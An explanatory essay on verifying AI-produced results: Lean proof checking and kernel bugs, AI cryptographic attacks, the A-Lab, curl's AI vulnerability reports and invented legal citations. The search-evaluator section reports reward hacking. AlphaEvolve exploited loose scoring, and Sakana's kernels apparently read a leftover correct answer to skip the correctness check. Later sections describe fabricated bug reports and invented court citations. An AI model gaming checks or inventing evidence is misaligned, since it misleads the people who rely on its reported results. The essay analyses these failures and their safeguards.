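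### How a proof checker works

Lean is the proof checker mathematicians use most, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A small program called the *kernel* works out the type of every piece of a proof, checks that the pieces fit together, and compares the type of the whole object with the statement. If a proof gives this function a proof of C instead of a proof of A, the kernel rejects it.

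People and AI systems usually write shorter instructions, which other software expands into the full proof object. As Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, errors in that software can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks whatever it produces. For the same reason, errors by the AI system can't either. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an AI agent whose proofs had to pass Lean resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, or 2.5%, and 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences, or 9%. The Erdős problems cost a few hundred dollars each to attempt. At $300 per attempt, each success would have cost about $12,000, but the failed attempts misled nobody.

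Checking a formal proof takes little computing time. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that one checker gets through Mathlib, a shared library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Writing proofs in Lean's language used to be the laborious part. Hales notes that people spent about 20 work-years on a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Proofs of this size strain ordinary computers, however. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recalls that his machine ran out of memory on the Fermat proof and that he needed one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

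### Why the false-pass rate is close to zero

A wrong proof can pass only if there is a fault in the kernel, in Lean's logic, or in the software and hardware that run the kernel. The kernel is small enough for experts to study closely, and Breitner says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that they found very few serious faults in it over many years. That changed in 2026, when AI models became good at finding such faults.

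In July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd. The disproof was wrong, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a slightly outdated version of nanoda, a separate checker written in another programming language. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) explains that the two checkers had unrelated faults, and that nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of receiving the report. According to the release note, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a malicious program could have used the kernel fault to prove any statement.

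Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took the episode as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. But an AI system specialised in security then found more faults in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. A third checker, lean4lean, shared a fault with the kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. A second checker therefore helps to the extent that its developers worked independently, as with laboratory assays.

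Lean now comes with a checker called con-leche, which has a formal proof that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming standard set theory is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but not in the compiler that turns it into a program. To reduce that risk, Breitner had AI translate the checker into another programming language, so that a false proof could pass only if two compilers had matching faults.

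Breitner has not seen an AI agent exploit such a fault unless someone asked it to. Lean's manual, The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, still advises people to treat unreviewed AI proofs as if they were malicious, and lists increasingly strict checks:

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor | Show that the kernel has accepted the proof |
| List of axioms | Reveals gaps and extra assumptions, including in earlier results that the proof uses |
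| Replaying the stored proof | Catches code that bypassed the kernel |
| Comparing with a trusted statement | Shows that the code proves the intended formal statement, and isolates harmful code |

### What a proof checker can't settle

Even the strictest of these checks is reliable only if someone wrote the formal statement correctly. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, which counts zero as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is harmless because no proof of a false statement will pass. It is more dangerous to write a statement that is trivially true by accident. For example, a theorem about numbers that are both above 3 and below 3 applies to no numbers at all, so the kernel will correctly accept a trivial proof of it.

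Checking a statement is usually much easier than checking its proof, but not always. Buzzard estimates that a reader would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions to understand the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups.

The statement may also be correct but cover less than the paper does. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't include a statement of the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. The kernel made no mistake in these cases, but a reader who assumed that the Lean code proved the main theorem would be wrong.

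One paper in that release refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), and Anthropic published its own refutation the same day. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of n on-off switches satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. ETH said that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, OpenAI's paper gives an algorithm whose running time is roughly

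2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c.

OpenAI's Lean code proves a slightly weaker bound, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. That fraction also shrinks to zero, so the code still refutes ETH. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), both labs' Lean proofs also counted steps on a theoretical machine, while their papers referred to a model of an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, a volunteer, pointed out this gap on the day of the announcements and 11 days later reported checks that closed it. Another volunteer, Totó Busnello, read both formal statements by hand. Anthropic had kept its statement file short so readers could do this.

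Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that when an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, it can change the argument until the kernel accepts it, so the check may not verify the written version. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The objection matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse its steps, but it doesn't affect the formal theorem, which rests on the argument that Lean checked.

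Google DeepMind's December 2026 result concerns the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. If √−5 is allowed, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). An object called the class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails in each system. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often class groups have various features. For imaginary quadratic fields, the systems built from the square roots of negative numbers, they predicted that the class group contains, on average, exactly 2 elements whose fifth power is the identity (the group's equivalent of 1).

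The agents proved this in a 191-page paper with the mathematician Carlo Pagano. *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that mathematicians had proved the corresponding result for 3 in 1971, but for 5 had not even shown that the average was finite. DeepMind's system translated the main theorems into Lean, and the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement defines the average in the usual way, over all such systems up to a given size, as that size grows. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that DeepMind had not yet released the Lean code when it announced the result. Once it does, anyone will be able to rerun the check with little effort.

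A proof checker also can't show whether a theorem is useful or why it is true. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that Anthropic's algorithm beats trying every setting only when there are more than 10^10000 switches. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so nobody will ever use the algorithm on such a problem. The refutation matters for theory because, by Anthropic's count, over 800 papers assumed ETH or a stronger hypothesis. Their conclusions may still be true, but they have lost that support.

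A proof can be checked before people understand it well. Within days, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler refutations of ETH, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes another from a month later. Understanding why the Riemann hypothesis is true may take longer. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved a general form of it with Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) says that Alpöge released no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the code proves Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis, so they could be sure it was true even though no one could yet explain why.

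### Factorisations and a broken signature scheme

A short calculation can confirm some AI results without a proof checker. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and researchers measure progress in factoring against a public list of challenge numbers. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On September 3, Eric Lu of Cognition used the company's AI agent, Devin, to factor an 862-bit number. On September 19, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number. In both projects, AI agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors.

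An 896-bit number has 270 digits, but a laptop can confirm its factors with one multiplication in well under a millisecond, so the result doesn't depend on trusting Weis, Claude or the modified software. The multiplication doesn't check other parts of the report, such as how much the agents contributed. It also doesn't test Weis' inference, which depends on cost estimates, that many organisations with large fleets of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys.

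Attacks on encryption schemes are often harder to confirm. HAWK is a method for signing digital documents that is meant to resist quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Working with one researcher, Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000.

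Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and halving the number of bits removes far more than half the work of an attack. Breaking a key with 128 bits of strength takes about 2^128 steps, while breaking one with 64 bits takes about 2^64, or 18 billion billion times fewer. If an attack produces a forged signature, the scheme's verification program can confirm it at once. But a sound attack may require too much computation to run at full size. Experts then have to check the mathematics, perhaps with the help of trial attacks on smaller keys.

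HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published the attack. They knew the scheme better than anyone and had good reason to look for a mistake in Anthropic's work, so their decision is strong evidence that the attack works. Reviewers had spent two years on HAWK without discovering that it was much weaker than its designers believed. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery harmed no users.

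### Search guided by a programmed score

Many problems have no single right answer, but a program can score each attempt. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, uses such a score to guide a search. A person writes an evaluator and a simple starting program. The system then repeats a cycle:

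1. It picks two earlier programs, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in a prompt.
2. A language model writes a new version.
3. The evaluator runs the new program, discards it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid result, and otherwise scores it.
4. The system stores the program with its score, so that later prompts can build on it.

The system keeps several separate groups of programs and regularly replaces the weaker groups with copies of programs from the stronger ones. This stops one early success from taking over the whole search.

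One of the problems was to find large *cap sets*. In the version that FunSearch improved, each point has eight coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, and no three points may lie on a line. (Lines wrap around, so 0 follows 2.) The largest previously known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. To confirm the result, a program takes each of the 130,816 pairs of points, works out the one point that would complete a line, and checks that this point isn't in the set.

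AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) extends the method to longer programs and uses stronger models. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. A person can confirm this exactly by expanding the algebra. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres. The evaluator for that task was a simulator, so the search could have found a rule that worked only in simulation. Google therefore measured the results again after introducing the rule, and found that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

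Evaluators with looser rules can reward the wrong thing. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, report that AlphaEvolve exploited weaknesses in their scoring, such as too large an allowance for rounding errors. They had to spend time designing evaluators it couldn't exploit.

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, made a similar mistake in public. In February 2025 it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used an evolutionary search to write faster programs, called kernels, for Nvidia graphics processors. These are unrelated to Lean's kernel. The evaluator ran and timed each kernel and compared its output with that of a standard program. Sakana reported that some kernels were 10 to 100 times faster than the standard ones.

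Outside users soon tested the published kernels. One that Sakana had listed as about 150 times faster was actually about three times slower. One user suspected that this kernel passed without doing the calculation, by reading the right answer that the standard program had left in memory. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, according to TechCrunch's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* (2025).

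The search made this fault much more damaging than it would have been for an ordinary programmer. Kernels that skip the work have the best times, so the worst errors collect at the top of the ranking, as they do with docking scores. Unlike docking, this system also puts its top-ranked kernels into later prompts as examples to improve on, which spreads the flaw to new kernels.

A quick second check would have exposed the most extreme results. A kernel has to read its inputs and write its outputs, and the processor's memory speed sets a minimum time for this, so any kernel that appears faster must be skipping some of the work. Running each winning kernel in a fresh process, where no earlier answer remains in memory, would also have caught the suspected trick. Only the few kernels worth publishing would have needed this test.

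### The A-Lab and its X-ray patterns

The A-Lab is an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, that makes inorganic compounds. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported that in 17 days it tried to make 58 compounds that computer calculations had predicted to be stable, and succeeded with 41. Software proposed recipes based on earlier publications, and robots mixed and heated the powders.

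The A-Lab also checked its own products. It fired X-rays at each powder and recorded the angles at which they scattered. The pattern of peaks depends on how the atoms are arranged. Machine-learning software matched the peaks to possible compounds, and an automated calculation then adjusted a model of the mixture until it fitted the pattern. A run counted as a success if the target compound made up more than half of the product.

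In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the A-Lab's diffraction patterns and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They found that many of the automated fits were poor. A more serious problem was that the predictions placed each element at its own fixed positions in the crystal, whereas in real crystals similar elements often share positions at random. About two-thirds of the reported successes were probably known materials with this kind of disorder.

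Ordered and disordered versions of a crystal can have nearly the same X-ray pattern, since the main peaks depend mostly on the overall arrangement of the atoms. The ordered version typically has some extra, weaker peaks. A check for a rough fit to the target pattern will therefore pass the disordered compound too. Such a check may rarely pass completely different compounds but very often pass these similar ones, which the recipes tended to produce. As with drug assays, repeating the measurement wouldn't have removed this kind of error.

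Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but argued that the purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a fair defence of the robots, which did make compounds without human help, but a weaker defence of the word "novel", which depended on the analysis. Even if an expert had needed a full working day to check each of the A-Lab's 41 successes, the work would have taken about eight weeks, a short time for a claim of 41 discoveries. The experts could also have searched for known disordered compounds made of the same elements before they looked at any peaks.

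### Correct results that cause harm

All of these checks test whether a result is right, and a right result can still do harm. In the formulas, V is the value of a good proposal that someone uses, and so far it has been positive. A working attack on encryption may be valuable to researchers but do great harm to people whose messages it exposes. Even a check that accepts no errors (f = 0) doesn't prevent this harm, because the attack is a correct result. The check may even add to the danger, because a criminal who couldn't tell a real attack from a mistaken one can use one that a computer has confirmed.

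Anthropic's lattice-cryptography papers of November 2026 needed both kinds of judgement. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and several encryption methods rely on lattice problems that researchers had expected to be hard even for quantum computers. An internal Claude model found the results, and Lean confirmed the proofs. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), one of the four papers describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems with extra structure in a time that grows far more slowly than exponentially.

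Lean couldn't determine whether the attack threatened systems in use, so a panel of cryptographers assessed the threat in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They found that the attack doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for exchanging keys and signing data, but they expect it to improve. They advised organisations to continue moving to quantum-resistant methods. Unlike a checked proof, an assessment of harm can go out of date when someone extends the result, so experts have to repeat it.

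The assessment is also of little use unless it comes before publication, whereas people can check a proof at any time. Anthropic and OpenAI had told the US government about weaknesses that their models had found in cryptography. In December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The labs said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. British officials said that unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use were separate from the lattice papers.

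Keeping a finding secret also limits who can check it. When Anthropic published the HAWK attack, the scheme's designers could examine it and withdraw the scheme within a day, and no users had to replace anything. Publishing a weakness in a widely used system would also let defenders examine it, but replacing the system could take years, and attackers could read the details too. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, since nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. On that view, secrecy mainly gives defenders time, and is justified only if they use it to replace the weak systems.

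## Software vulnerability reports: when someone else pays for the check

HAWK's designers had one attack to examine, but maintainers of widely used software now receive reports of possible flaws every day. Many senders used AI to find the flaw or write the report. A report can cost a few cents to produce, but checking it can take hours of work by maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

One of the fullest records of vulnerability reports comes from curl, a free program and code library that transfers data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and still leads the project, regularly publishes figures on the reports it receives. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) says curl has perhaps 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions, so a serious flaw could do harm almost anywhere.

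### From invented flaws to real ones

In April 2019, curl started a *bug bounty*, a scheme that pays people for reporting vulnerabilities, which are faults an attacker could exploit. A sponsor covered the payments, which were typically about $500 for a minor flaw and almost $5,000 for a serious one (Stenberg, 2024, *curl bug-bounty stats*). After six years, curl had received 520 reports and confirmed 78 of them (15%) as vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *Updated bug bounty stats, six years in*. Another 104 described ordinary bugs, and Stenberg had marked only 11 as "AI slop".

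The share of reports that were real vulnerabilities fell below 5% in 2025. In an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg examined one of the invented reports. It attributed a nonexistent crash to a nonexistent function and included a made-up record of a debugging session. In his weekly emails of December 13, 20 and 27, 2025, he counted a total of 27 submissions through the bounty platform HackerOne, two of which proved to be real vulnerabilities. Some of the others took a long time to disprove. But people had also used AI tools to find all three vulnerabilities that curl was preparing to announce in mid-December.

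curl stopped paying for reports on February 1, 2026. Fewer arrived at first, but from March there were more than ever, and they were much better. In April, Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, reported that 15% to 16% were again turning out to be vulnerabilities. His weekly email of April 18, 2026 gives the rate as one report every 20 hours, compared with three or four a week in mid-2025. The last two columns of the table are estimates from these figures.

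| Period | Reports per month | Share that were vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per month | Other reports per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024 | about 6 | 15% | 0.9 | 5 |
| Mid-2025 | about 15 | under 5% | under 0.8 | at least 14 |
| April 2026 | about 36 | 15–16% | 5.6 | 30 |

The maintainers were confirming at least seven times as many vulnerabilities a month as in mid-2025, but they also had to deal with about twice as many reports that weren't vulnerabilities. Reports came in bursts. Curl received 18 reports on one day in May, as many as it did in two months of 2024, according to Stenberg's weekly email of May 18, 2026.

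The maintainers were so tired by summer that they refused all vulnerability reports in July, a pause Stenberg (2026) had announced in *curl summer of bliss*. They feared a rush when they reopened in August, but only seven reports arrived in the first week, one of them a real vulnerability. By early September they had a long queue again.

### Why better reports take longer to check

A maintainer can often reject an invented report by checking whether the function it names exists. A plausible report takes much more work, because someone has to understand the fault, work out whether an attacker could use it and decide how serious it is. In his talk, Stenberg said this takes hours to days per report, and better reports take longer.

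A higher share of valid reports may therefore not reduce the work per real vulnerability. Suppose the average report took one hour to assess when 5% were real and takes eight hours now that 15.5% are. Maintainers would have spent 20 hours per real vulnerability before and would spend about 52 now.

Much of this work goes into judging severity. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for flaws, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

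| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The base rate of good findings was 91% if any real fault counts, but 11% if only vulnerabilities do. Each finding came with a *reproducer*, a test that triggers the fault. Running it can confirm that the fault exists, but not that an attacker could exploit it or that any user will encounter it. The one finding that was completely wrong came with a suggested fix that would have introduced the vulnerability the finding reported.

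Many AI-found faults appear only with combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. Announcing one as a vulnerability makes work for curl and everyone who then has to update, so even a correct report can do more harm than good. The project has begun to raise the standard for the lowest severity level, which explains part of the 11%. It can't ignore minor vulnerabilities altogether, because someone can appeal and have another organisation list them.

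### What triage costs

*Triage* means sorting findings into those that need action and those that don't. Stenberg's talk quotes an example from Contrast Security, a security software company. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 in fees and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, triage would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000. In the example, 5% of the findings are assumed to be real.

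| | Whole scan | Per finding | Per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating the findings | $315 | $0.09 | $1.77 |
| Triage | $128,000 | $36 | $719 |

Triage costs about 400 times as much as generating the findings. Contrast Security may gain from making such scans look expensive, and the result depends heavily on two assumptions, the triage time per finding and the share of findings that are real. If triage took four hours per finding, as it easily could at curl, each real flaw would cost about $5,750. If triage took the original 30 minutes but 15% of findings were real, each real flaw would cost about $240. That share is realistic for some scans. In October 2025, curl finished working through 809 possible issues from two AI tools, and about 15% were real problems that it fixed, according to Stenberg's weekly email of October 17.

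Contrast Security's scan rated 1,000 of its findings as high severity. Triaging only those would cost $36,000, but skipping the rest makes sense only if the ratings are informative. curl's experience suggests that AI tools often overstate severity.

### Who gains from sending a report

A company that scans its own code pays for both the scan and the triage, so it has good reason to stop when triage costs more than finding the flaws is worth. Someone who scans another project's code and sends in the results pays only for the scan, because the project has to do the triage.

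Suppose a report costs $1 to generate and send, and a sponsor pays the sender $500 if the maintainers confirm it. The maintainers confirm 90% of real flaws and no false ones, so sending reports is profitable if more than about 0.2% are real. If triage costs the maintainers $36 per report and a real flaw is worth $1,000 to them, checking is worthwhile only if at least 4% are real. If 1% are real, someone who sends 1,000 reports spends $1,000 and earns $4,500, while the maintainers spend $36,000 to find nine flaws worth $9,000.

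The maintainers can't easily discard the reports unread, even though these figures alone would justify it. One of the nine flaws might be serious, and an attacker with the same tools could find it too. Fixing it would mostly benefit users, few of whom pay for the work. Paying customers kept their service during the July pause, but no new customers signed up.

curl's policy blamed the bounty for tempting people to invent problems, as TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reports. But money explains only part of what happened. HackerOne's data showed that Ruby, Node and Rails, open-source projects that also paid bounties, had no comparable rise in reports over the year before curl's bounty ended. And curl's own reports doubled after the payments stopped. Senders may also want public credit, publicity for their tools or simply better software.

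### The same problem elsewhere

QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, has seen a similar change in its bug reports. In *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, Bennée (2026) dates the jump in reports to about March 2026, when curl's reports also changed. QEMU had not just ended a bounty, so better AI models are a more likely explanation for curl's improvement than the end of its bounty payments.

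One sender filed 120 seemingly valid issues with QEMU in a few minutes. Another report was nearly 4,000 words long, which takes about 16 minutes to read at a normal speed. If all 120 issues had been that long, reading them would have taken 32 hours. Stenberg considers invented reports practically gone, but Bennée finds bad reports harder to recognise as they become more plausible. Nearly half of QEMU's open confidential issues concern parts of the code with too few maintainers, and people are unlikely ever to look at them.

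The problem also affects code contributions to open-source projects. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, who estimated that about a quarter of proposed code changes were "low quality or AI-generated", rising to nearly a third on projects with more than 50 contributors. That category includes good code written with AI, so these figures aren't error rates. Maintainers of the large projects now worry more about burnout than about code quality.

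A correct report can still be worthless if someone else has already sent it, which happens more often when many people run the same tools. Wordfence, which runs a bounty programme for flaws in WordPress software, sorted 759 submissions in December 2025 (Wordfence, 2026). It classed 83 as duplicates, rejected 198 and ruled 329 out of scope, leaving 149, or about 20%.

### Real flaws found and fixed

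The flood of reports has also made software safer. By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, including some found by scans the project had agreed to. That was more than its bounty program had produced in the program's first six years. Engineers at the company Aisle used AI tools to find 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities over about a year, and contributed dozens of code changes.

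According to Stenberg's talk, Firefox fixed 271 vulnerabilities in spring 2026, and Chrome fixed 127, up from 30. These totals don't show how many AI found, but the flaws were already in the software, and attackers could have found them with similar tools.

Most of the new findings are minor, but not all. In September, an Anthropic researcher used OSS Scanner to find a flaw in curl that could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading data to it. Stenberg thinks a successful attack would be very difficult, but this was curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023. The report included a complete reproducer, and the maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours. The 45 mostly trivial findings in November came from the same scanner, so the maintainers can't safely ignore its reports just because most are minor.

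Confirming a flaw doesn't protect anyone until developers fix it and users install the update. HackerOne (2026) reports that the number of open valid reports on its platform rose 131% from 2024 to 2026, even though companies fixed critical flaws much faster. On these programmes, repairs have become a bottleneck in addition to checks, and both require time from limited staff.

### Whose costs the remedies change

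| Remedy | Sender | Maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| End payments | Loses the reward | Save time only if fewer bad reports arrive |
| Require a reproducer | Does slightly more work | Reject invented faults quickly, but still have to judge severity |
| Charge a deposit | Pays for rejected reports | Recover some costs, but have to handle payments and disputes |
| Limit reports per sender | Has to choose what to send | Have fewer reports to check, but may miss real flaws |
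| Require AI triage first | Pays for the extra check | Have fewer reports to check if the AI rejects bad ones |

Ending payments is the simplest remedy, but curl's experience suggests that it doesn't work for long when people have other reasons to submit reports and the reports take little effort to produce.

Requiring a reproducer works well against invented faults, because maintainers can run the test on a computer and see whether anything happens. They should run it in isolation, since the test itself could be malicious. The requirement discourages fewer senders than it once did. Stenberg says that writing a reproducer used to be difficult and now takes "a prompt or two". Bennée asks senders to write theirs in QEMU's existing test framework, so that maintainers don't have to learn an unfamiliar one. He also asks for a proposed fix, which often explains the fault better than pages of text.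 But maintainers have to check the fix too, and curl's maintainers usually had to write their own for the OSS Scanner findings.

A deposit that senders lose when maintainers reject a report would directly change senders' incentives. In the earlier example, a $36 deposit would raise the base rate at which sending is worthwhile from 0.2% to about 8%, above the 4% at which checking is worthwhile. Stenberg has so far rejected the related idea of an entry fee, because handling international payments and refunds takes work and a fee would deter some people with real findings. Deposits would also cause disputes over severity. About 43% of curl's reports in 2026 described ordinary bugs, and it isn't obvious whether those senders should get their money back.

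Limits on each sender need no payments, but people can get around them. According to LWN, Stenberg found that banning people did little when they could open a new account the next day. Limits can also block good reports. Apple caps how many reports a researcher can have open at once, according to a *Financial Times* account relayed by Leong (2026) in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*. The security company Bynario used AI to find more than 50 possible macOS flaws, including one that could give an attacker full control of a Mac. Apple's system blocked the report of that flaw because Bynario had reached its limit.

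If senders choose which reports to submit at random, a limit on submissions removes good and bad reports in equal proportion, so it has a discriminating power of 1. The limit works better if senders can tell which findings matter most and send those first. Raising the limit for people with a good record would also help, because their reports have a higher base rate of good findings. Aisle's engineers, for example, would earn a high limit at curl.

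curl has also tried to share the work more widely. Since October 26, 2026, it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help to assess them. This doesn't reduce the total work, and it gives attackers slightly more time to use a flaw before a fix is out, so the project still handles serious flaws in private.

Three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey already use AI to help vet code changes, and QEMU is testing it on bug reports, but the projects then bear the cost. Senders could run the same kind of check before they submit. If an AI check in the Contrast Security example passed 90% of real flaws and 10% of false findings, it would leave about 500 of the 3,560 findings, and triage would cost about $112 per real flaw instead of $719.

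Such a check may miss the errors that now take up most of the maintainers' time. When someone scanned curl with Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026, the AI rechecked every finding against the code and labelled five vulnerabilities "confirmed". Stenberg and his colleagues agreed with one. Three of the others were documented behaviour, and one was an ordinary bug. Senders also have little reason to run a stricter check unless bad reports have consequences for them, so this remedy would probably work best alongside a deposit or a limit.

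## Uses where the check is skipped or missing

The maintainers of curl check a report before they change any code, even when they are overwhelmed. In many other uses, people rely on AI output that nobody has checked. Lawyers skip checks they could easily do. Voters have nothing to compare a chatbot's answer with. Doctors have to check AI-written notes against their memory of the visit. And an AI system that acts by itself may finish before anyone checks what it is doing.

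If nobody checks, bad proposals pass as often as good ones, so the discriminating power is 1 and the residual error rate is 1 − p. For example, if a generator is right 95% of the time, 5% of the output its users receive is wrong, even if those errors would have been easy to catch.

### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, and language models sometimes invent decisions that sound real. In the best-known case, from 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six invented decisions. When the court questioned them, they submitted opinions that ChatGPT had also written. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Asking ChatGPT for the opinions did not verify the citations, because it could invent an opinion as easily as a citation.

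Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started this database of court decisions in 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it listed 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. The quarterly counts for 2026 were 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think the total is large. But courts may rule months after a lawyer files a brief, so these figures partly reflect how people used AI earlier in the year.

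With a few exceptions, the database covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI or how many fakes went unnoticed. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US cases in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. In the 158 lawyer cases with a dollar amount, the median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. These amounts include orders to pay the other side's legal fees.

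Finding out whether a case exists takes little time or money. The nonprofit Free Law Project has a free lookup page that takes one citation at a time. At a minute each, the citations in a 30-citation brief would take half an hour to check. It also offers software that checks a whole brief at once against more than 18 million citations. In *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) matches four kinds of error to the checks that catch them. The times below are rough estimates for a brief with 30 citations.

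| Error | What catches it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | Looking up the citation | 30 minutes by hand |
| The case is real but doesn't support the point | Reading the case carefully | 10 hours, at 20 minutes per case |
| A later court overturned the case | A citator, a service that tracks later rulings | Perhaps an hour, plus a subscription |
| The argument hurts the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | Depends on the case |

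Lawyers have reasons to skip even the half-hour check. If a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, the check costs $150. For a lawyer who considers only a $3,000 penalty, checking is worthwhile if the chance of being penalised is above 5%, and a lawyer who trusts the AI will probably put that chance much lower. This calculation leaves out the harm to clients and to the lawyer's reputation, and penalties can be much larger. In New York, a federal judge imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

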